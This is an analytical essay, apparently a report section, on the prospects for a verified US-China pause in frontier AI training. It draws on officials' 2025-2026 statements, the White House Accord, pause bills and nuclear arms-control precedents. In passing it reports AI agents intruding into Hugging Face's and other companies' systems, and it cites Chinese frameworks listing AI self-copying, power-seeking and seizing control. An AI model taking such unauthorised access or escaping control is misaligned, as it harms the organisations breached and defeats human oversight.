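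In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. His position rules out a treaty under which a world agency could halt American training runs, but not an agreement in which the US and Chinese governments each stop their own companies. The administration was open to some international verification. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust.

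### Trump, Bessent and Johnson in September 2026

Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay. He told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He conceded that "we can put guardrails" (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026), but also said that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

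Trump told Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia, in a call that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Mint. On 26 September, just after agreeing with Xi Jinping to set up a channel for AI safety, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax has little reason to pause even if China does. Proof that China had paused might only encourage the US government to speed up.

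Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China on AI, gives a different reason. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him on pausing: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

Bessent claims that falling behind would be disastrous and that China would carry on if the United States paused. Both claims are compatible with an assurance game. His argument rules out a unilateral pause, but it would be much weaker if China did stop.

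He also shares Vance's suspicion of large companies. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told a House committee that the administration wanted "the optimal growth rate" for AI and that large laboratories must not gain "regulatory capture", or control over the rules meant to restrain them. The optimal rate could be slower than the fastest one, but he was arguing for more innovation and more open models as well as safety.

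On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer's *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026)). Two days later he said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026)). Both statements fit his promise in March to "regulate only where we must", in a speech published by Speaker Johnson's office (2026).

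In 2025, "AI moratorium" in Congress usually meant a pause on enforcing state AI laws, not a pause on training like the one Johnson rejected in 2026. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Matsui's office (2025) published a letter that November opposing a second attempt.

Johnson does not object to a laboratory slowing down on its own. Murphy reports that Johnson and the White House science adviser would both leave that decision to the companies.

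### The White House Accord and Clayton's office

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for advanced AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists their four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor what AI models can do
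- internal teams to run those controls
- cooperation with independent outside auditors
- an independent committee to supervise the teams

Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. None of the four commitments limits training or obliges a company to stop if an auditor finds a problem. The Accord doesn't rule out a pause, and better monitoring could give a company evidence that it needed one.

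Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By then it should also announce how it will prevent its models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The companies are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold the first committee meeting by the same date. Anthropic could therefore start its postponed pretraining run in January before its committee had met.

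In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to iDNES.cz, its task is to coordinate federal work so that the United States continues to lead the world in superintelligence. Clayton would be well placed to judge how far China was behind and whether it was cheating on an agreement. But an office with that task has no obvious reason to recommend slowing down, unless Clayton concludes that losing control of AI would also mean losing the lead.

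### November's talks with China

Bessent set out the administration's aims for its dialogue with Beijing on 10 November. The aims were to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development.

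Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this understanding appears in none of the written statements released after the talks.

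VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. In Shenzhen he sounded more cautious, calling the technology "almost completely good" but saying "we have to be careful". He seems willing to accept some safeguards, as long as nobody can use them to slow the industry down.

### What the statements rule out

| Statement | Would it rule out a US pause while China continues? | Would it rule out a joint pause? | Would it rule out binding international control? |
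|---|---|---|---|
| Vance in Paris, February 2025 | In effect | Not addressed | Only if the rules held AI back |
| Vance's interview, May 2025 | He doubted that it was possible | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | In effect | Not addressed | Critical of it, but no outright refusal |
| Kratsios at the UN, September 2025 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes |
| Bessent, September 2026 | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |
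| Johnson, September 2026 | Yes, if Congress imposed it | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Trump on the "hoax" and "brakes", September 2026 | Yes | In effect | Not addressed |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| Trump on "globalist regulation", reported in November 2026 | Yes | In effect | Yes |

Only Trump's remarks seem to exclude a joint pause, but his view counts for more than his officials' views. No one said in these statements whether Washington would accept a limit on frontier training that bound both countries and that each could verify.

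The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is the nearest thing to a reciprocal limit. It restricts how each side uses AI, but not how capable the AI may become. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*) and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. So the US government can accept limits alongside China, at least when they require little of it and nobody checks compliance.

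In his September essay, Amodei ranks possible agreements between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty, as The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* explains. The easiest is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a substantial slowdown or pause. Washington has accepted one restriction on use and is discussing test methods with China, which is less than agreeing to common tests. Neither is a step towards a speed limit unless both governments want one.

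Bessent may see some value in negotiating while the United States is ahead. In May he said that he didn't think China would be discussing AI with Washington if China were leading (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On that reasoning, Washington should want to agree on limits before its lead shrinks, and a verified joint pause could preserve much of that lead. Beijing would have reason to wait until it had caught up further.

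### Who in Congress wants a pause?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the most far-reaching pause. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules.

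The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the new department's secretary would adjust every year. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such models, or deploy ones they had not yet released. On a strict reading, these rules would also prevent a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

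The threshold is low by current standards. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so the bill would stop much more than the next generation of frontier models.

The bill would also create a unilateral pause. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill calls for international agreements to prevent superintelligence abroad, but the American pause would start without them and end when the department was ready, whatever China had done. If that took 18 months, China would be two months ahead when the pause ended, assuming the central numbers used earlier, a seven-month lag and China moving at half the frontier's old pace. If China kept up the full pace, it would be 11 months ahead. A president who wanted a short pause could staff the department quickly and write weak rules.

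Neither chamber has passed the bill. The Senate version, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House version, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sanders plans to revive the bill in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

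The new Congress should be more receptive, since Democrats won both chambers in November (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Representative Yassamin Ansari, another of the bill's original sponsors, wants her party to put a pause on its agenda from the first day. But Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. Republican leaders said in March that they wanted to "beat China in the global AI race" (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). Garekar thinks significant legislation is unlikely before a major incident (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

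Some Republicans do support federal controls. In September 2025 Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee. Such a law could delay a release, but a company could keep training models while it waited. Amodei's proposed waiting period would come closer to a speed limit.

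Sanders and other lawmakers had earlier proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would limit the growth of compute but not stop anyone from training on existing chips. Local voters have been more successful. Landes reports that about 33 of some 45 data-centre measures on ballots in November passed with restrictions, though voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

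State legislators could try to go further than the pacing framework that the sponsors in New York, Illinois and California requested. But if one state banned training frontier models, companies could train them in another, and Congress could override the ban.

### What could a president do without Congress?

A president can negotiate with China and sign an executive agreement without asking the Senate. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement this way, and Trump left it without asking Congress. Chinese leaders might therefore doubt that an American pause would outlast the president who agreed to it. A treaty would be harder for a successor to abandon, but it needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

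Making American companies obey the agreement is harder. Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A president who ordered every laboratory to stop training would probably face the same challenge. Biden's more modest 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report very large training runs. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

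Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. He could withdraw the order at any time, but that would not give an agency the power to require licences. Congress would have to pass a law to grant that power, and also to introduce criminal penalties or create a new department.

A president may have more freedom to help companies that want to pause together. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Lawyers could dispute whether an agreement to train less counts as helping national defence. The president would also first have to find a threat to national defence, which would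 be difficult for Trump while he calls the danger a hoax.

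## What has China said about pausing?

Bessent says China won't pause, but no Chinese official appears to have publicly ruled out a pause or offered one. Washington has not publicly proposed a joint halt to frontier training, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one. Chinese officials have promised to keep AI under human control, complained about American export controls and agreed to discuss risks with the United States.

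Chinese statements vary in how reliably they indicate policy. A speech by Xi or a document from the State Council, China's cabinet, is the best guide. Foreign Ministry spokespeople give the approved line, but often in stock phrases that don't bind the government. State newspapers can be harsher than the ministry and don't announce policy. Scientists speak for themselves, although some also advise the government.

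### The official line on AI

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls on developers to always keep AI under human control, and on governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk. It also affirms every country's equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes using technological monopolies or exclusive groups to hold other countries back. A pause that the United States and its allies designed among themselves and then pressed on China would conflict with these principles, though one that stopped everyone might fit them.

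Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. Much of it would speed AI up, for example by encouraging countries to build data centres and share open-source models, but it also supports risk testing and the exchange of information about threats. At the same conference, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to coordinate national rules and help developing countries benefit from AI. It was established in July 2026. Li did not propose it as a venue for talks about a pause, though it could one day host them.

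Xi has since offered the BRICS group of emerging economies a larger role in open-source AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), he presents China as the pioneer of an open-source AI community and wants a governance framework among developing countries. Open-source AI would be awkward to combine with a pause, since nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

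China's State Council set targets in its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could make progress towards these targets during a pause by spreading the use of models it already had. A government that cared mainly about applications would give up less by halting frontier training than one that wanted to build superintelligence first.

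Official documents also treat loss of control as a real danger. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2024, included the risk that AI might acquire resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second edition, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, but such a document takes months to write, so it can't have been a reply. According to Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), the new version updates the classification of risks and recommends technical countermeasures and ways to govern AI.

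The frameworks are nonbinding guidance, and their remedy for loss of control is better safeguards. Still, they give Beijing a reason to consider a pause, a reason that Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, does not have. The head of China's Ministry of State Security also recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, the Los Angeles Times reports. But the ministry may worry at least as much about foreign spies and domestic dissent as about AI escaping control.

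### The Foreign Ministry's two answers

On 14 September a journalist asked Guo about the American calls for a slowdown. He answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Xinhua's report mentions the chief executives' call to slow down but not what Amodei had written about China, so an English-speaking reader would naturally conclude that Guo was dismissing fears about AI.

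Global Times gives a fuller version of the question, in which the journalist also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security. It also translates Guo's answer differently, as a warning against "spreading threat narratives" rather than fear-mongering. This version suggests he was objecting to Amodei's fear of China, and not necessarily to anyone's fear of AI. The rest of his answer supports this reading, because it is about confrontation and competition between countries. He didn't say whether AI was dangerous or whether companies should slow down.

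The next day another journalist asked about the slowdown and how China assessed the risks of AI. Guo said AI was developing "at an incredible speed", which made it all the more important to "calibrate regulation" and promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

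Guo's two answers responded to different questions, so the second was not a retreat from the first. He attacked the accusation when asked about an American who called China a threat, and he acknowledged risk when asked about it directly. He also treated the speed of AI as something regulators must keep up with, not something governments should reduce. To "calibrate" regulation could mean making it stricter or, equally, avoiding rules that hold the industry back. Neither answer commits China to slowing down or rules it out.

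Guo's preference for the United Nations could be an obstacle to a joint pause, since the Trump administration rejects control by international bodies. But Beijing doesn't insist on working through the United Nations in every case. On 28 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, Guo repeated that the United Nations should have the central role and said in the same answer that China was willing to keep talking to the United States directly, Xinhua's Japanese service reported.

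### Why a slowdown with export controls looks like containment

Global Times had already replied to Amodei on 13 September, in an editorial that called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions". The newspaper, known for its nationalism, belongs to the group that publishes the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, so the editorial shows which argument the authorities were happy to see in print, but not what Chinese negotiators would accept.

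The charge has some basis. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. But he was open about all this, and he also wrote that slowing AI down globally would require cooperation with China. Global Times's complaint about his terms was fair, but it doesn't address his claim that AI is becoming harder to control.

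His timing made suspicion more likely, because a few days earlier the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many companies use distillation, and accused the United States of trying to monopolise the AI industry.

The complaint is also much older than Amodei's plan. When Vance criticised authoritarian states' use of AI in Paris in February 2025, Guo replied that China opposed "drawing ideological lines" and stretching the idea of national security, according to The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the United Nations, made almost the same objection in the Security Council in November 2026, the Egyptian site Sada El-Balad reported. China Daily, a state newspaper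 aimed at foreign readers, argued in a 12 November editorial that Washington contradicted itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting exports. So Beijing would probably have complained about export controls no matter who had proposed a slowdown.

The terms of a slowdown matter so much to China because it is behind. Even an equal slowdown would preserve the American lead. If American companies slowed to half their old speed while chip controls held China to a quarter of its own, a seven-month gap would grow to 13 months of progress in two years.

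A complete halt would be fairer, since neither side could use its chips for frontier training. But the side with more chips could serve more customers during the halt and move faster once it ended. This lowers the value of a joint pause to China. In the earlier assurance game, a country valued a joint pause at 10 and had to be 40 per cent sure that its rival would also pause. If continuing controls reduced that value to 8 for China, it would have to be 67 per cent sure. If they reduced it below 7, China would do better to race even if it were certain that the United States had stopped.

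Amodei wants the controls for the opposite reason, to keep democracies far enough ahead that they can slow down. The controls therefore make a slowdown acceptable to Washington but less acceptable to Beijing. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. She adds that each country wants to stop the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over it. No one in either government seems to have answered her question in public.

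### Scientists who want limits and executives who don't

Some of China's most respected AI scientists want much firmer limits than their government has proposed. Since 2023 they have met Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". They also wanted governments to require registration of training runs above certain thresholds. In Venice that September, they asked states to prepare together for emergencies and said that developers of the most capable models should have to make a convincing case that the models are safe before deploying them.

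These proposals could halt a particular training run but would not stop all frontier training. The red line on self-improvement resembles Amodei's idea of delaying the use of a new model to build the next one, and it was a joint Chinese and Western proposal two and a half years before his essay. That makes it harder to dismiss such limits as an American plan to contain China.

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, both work at Tsinghua University and helped to convene the dialogues. Both later signed the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, so the prohibition it calls for has serious backers in China. Signing it doesn't mean they want Chinese companies to stop training today's models, let alone to stop before American companies do.

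Two other participants are closer to policymaking. Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. The government listens to such people, but it is hard to tell how much. In 2024 Xi wrote to Yao to praise his career in Chinese universities. The letter is good evidence of Yao's standing, but it doesn't show that Xi agrees with him about superintelligence.

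Chinese executives have been less receptive. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, replied that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. Two months later, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said the greatest threat to humanity came from ceasing to innovate, not from the uncertainty that innovation brings. Both men were trying to catch up with OpenAI, so they had a commercial reason to say this, and both spoke long before AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence is more recent, and it is better evidence of a company's intentions because it has tens of billions of dollars behind it.

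An executive's opposition may matter less in China than in the United States, because Beijing has more power over its companies. It already requires developers to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, and it has discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 even though they are short of chips. Xi could probably stop frontier training without waiting for a new law, though foreigners would find it hard to confirm that he had.

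### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The two countries had held one such meeting under Biden, in Geneva in 2024. In September, their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, Bessent said the two sides wanted a hotline and a common understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control.

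Xi then visited Washington, where he said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026)). The governments announced two results, a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements:

| | White House, 25 September | State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
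| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese announcements differ most in what they call the technology. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House claimed the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "superintelligence". The Chinese announcement kept "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean AI in general, but it could cause real trouble in a treaty to pause work on "superintelligence", because most researchers use that word only for systems far beyond today's.

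The two accounts match on substance, and neither contains a limit on training. The channel may be the more useful of the two results. For example, if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident. The channel could also support the kind of pause that Alaga and Schuett propose for companies, in which one developer reports a danger and the others stop training similar models. The two governments have agreed on a way to report a danger, but they have not agreed that anyone would stop training in response.

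Even the plan for reporting incidents is vague. Bessent wants a channel for the US and China to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models, but public statements don't specify who will staff it or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

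The US government may not know when it has something to report. Two contributors to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao note that no federal law explicitly requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed reporting laws. The White House Accord doesn't require it either. The Super Intelligence Force is working on a reporting system but can't require companies to use it.

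### What came of the November exchange?

The governments were slow to say when they would next meet. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue's first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred him to the departments in charge, the financial news site Wallstreetcn reported. Taiwan's United Daily News later counted the September talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, as the first meeting, and reported that both sides had confirmed a second for 27 November.

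Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves before then, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres. It now requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The meeting went ahead anyway, and the official Chinese summary did not mention AI chips. Beijing can evidently discuss AI safety while the export controls remain, at least when the talks require little of it.

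The two leaders' accounts of Shenzhen differ more than the September announcements do. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (quoted in Frudd's *Bessent*, 2026). According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi may well want moderate regulations, but only Trump has said that he does. When a reporter asked what the "minimum guardrails" would involve, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

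On 24 November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. This might suit both governments, since China already has registration rules and Bessent wants to exchange testing methods. Such requirements would still let companies train any system they liked and keep it in-house.

Neither government appears to have confirmed that the meeting planned for 27 November took place, or announced any result from it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had said beforehand that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thought Trump was willing to talk partly because Trump was confident of the American lead. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which is expected to be their fourth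 meeting this year, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

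## What do holdout states in nuclear arms control show?

If China stayed out of a pause, the other states would have to decide whether to go ahead without it. Governments have faced similar decisions over nuclear weapons since 1963. Some holdouts were *tolerable*, meaning that the members kept to the treaty without them. Others were *blocking*, because the treaty couldn't take effect until they joined. A holdout can also be *fatal* if what it does outside the treaty gives a member reason to leave. China has been tolerable under one treaty, is blocking another, and helped end a third.

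| Treaty | Took effect | Members | Main states outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | October 1963 | 126 | France, China | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | March 1970 | 190 | India, Israel, Pakistan, and North Korea since 2003 | Still in force, with four nuclear-armed states outside |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | June 1988 | The United States and the Soviet Union, later its successors | China | Collapsed in August 2019 |
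| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | Not in force | 179 ratifications | Nine of the 44 states it needs | Almost no tests since 1996 |

### France, China and the 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, needed ratification only by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviet draft had also named France as an original party. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to drop France after the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, accepted that it was important for France to join later. France never joined, so requiring its signature would have let it block the treaty.

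The three original parties to the test ban kept to it even though France and China tested in the atmosphere. France carried out 46 atmospheric tests in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, argued that the United States could accept the test ban because, whatever another power learned from testing, American forces would still be able to survive a nuclear attack and destroy the attacker. The United States had about 28,000 warheads at the time and China had none. By 1980, after 16 years of testing, China had roughly 200.

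Members also gave up little under the treaty, since they could go on testing underground. The United States conducted roughly 700 more tests, about twice as many as before the treaty. Kennedy promised to keep the weapons laboratories active and ready to resume atmospheric tests, and any member could leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The treaty was therefore closer to a restriction on one method of development than to a pause.

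Kennedy still worried about China. In July 1963 he asked Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme, or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and Kennedy signed the treaty anyway. He evidently thought the danger China might one day pose was not a reason to keep testing in the atmosphere.

In the early 1970s, the Pentagon secretly collected data on the effects of nuclear tests by France, a treaty holdout, according to the National Security Archive (2013). State Department officials objected that this came close to taking part in the tests, which the treaty forbade, but Henry Kissinger allowed it. Members of an AI pause would face the same objection if they built on a holdout's open-weight models.

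France and China took years to stop their atmospheric tests. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, Greenpeace protested, and France held its last atmospheric series in 1974. The following year, President Gerald Ford approved technical help with France's underground testing, partly to discourage it from resuming atmospheric tests. China also wanted American help. One of its officials said in 1980 that China could stop atmospheric tests sooner if it got help with underground testing.

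Pressure from countries that had already tested nuclear weapons themselves carried less weight. When Washington complained in 1976 about fallout from a Chinese test, a Chinese diplomat replied that the Americans had "no credentials to raise this question". Beijing could say the same to American companies that ask for a slowdown while they are ahead. It is also unclear what alternative, comparable to underground testing, an AI pause could offer a country that wants more capable models.

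### What kept the number of nuclear states down?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire them. The treaty took effect after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it, so no outsider could block it.

France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. Joining didn't require them to disarm, because the treaty already counted them as nuclear powers, but it committed them not to help other countries get the bomb. China had not yet made that commitment in the early 1980s, when it reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium.

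In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty helped keep the number down, but much of the effect came from security guarantees, supply controls and direct pressure.

West Germany and Japan could do without their own nuclear weapons because they had American protection. In the mid-1970s Washington pushed South Korea to give up a weapons programme by threatening to reconsider their alliance. India sought protection after China's first test but never got a guarantee it trusted. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States signed in 1994, and Russia later invaded it. A government offered protection in return for stopping frontier AI would probably think of Ukraine.

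Supply controls slowed some countries down. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such sales. Pakistan got round the restrictions. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, bought parts from European companies, and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main rule, although India still hadn't joined the NPT. A country that holds out for long enough may be allowed nuclear trade without joining the treaty.

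Direct pressure also had mixed results. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, though the end of the Cold War and of apartheid probably mattered more than sanctions. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan for their 1998 tests but lifted most of them within about three years.

North Korea was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before it became a holdout. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recounts that it announced its withdrawal in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and left in 2003. Many members don't accept that the withdrawal was lawful, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

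Most members could tolerate these outsiders, but neighbouring countries often could not. India built a bomb partly in response to China's, and Pakistan partly in response to India's. Similarly, an AI holdout that seemed harmless to the United States might give a neighbour reason to stay out of a pause.

### The test ban that nine states are blocking

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) also forbids underground tests. It takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. These are the states that took part in the negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported on 1 September that nine of them were still missing:

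- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it.
- Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.
- India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed.

The negotiators chose this rule so that no country capable of building a bomb could stay outside. It also gave every country on the list a veto, so Egypt, which has no nuclear weapons, can block the treaty as effectively as the United States can. India said before the treaty opened for signature that it would not sign, so it was already clear that the treaty might never take effect.

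Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026) lists the 44-state rule among the treaty's weaknesses. Supporters accepted the text mainly because they expected it to make testing disreputable, and it largely has. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed, have carried out all the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature.

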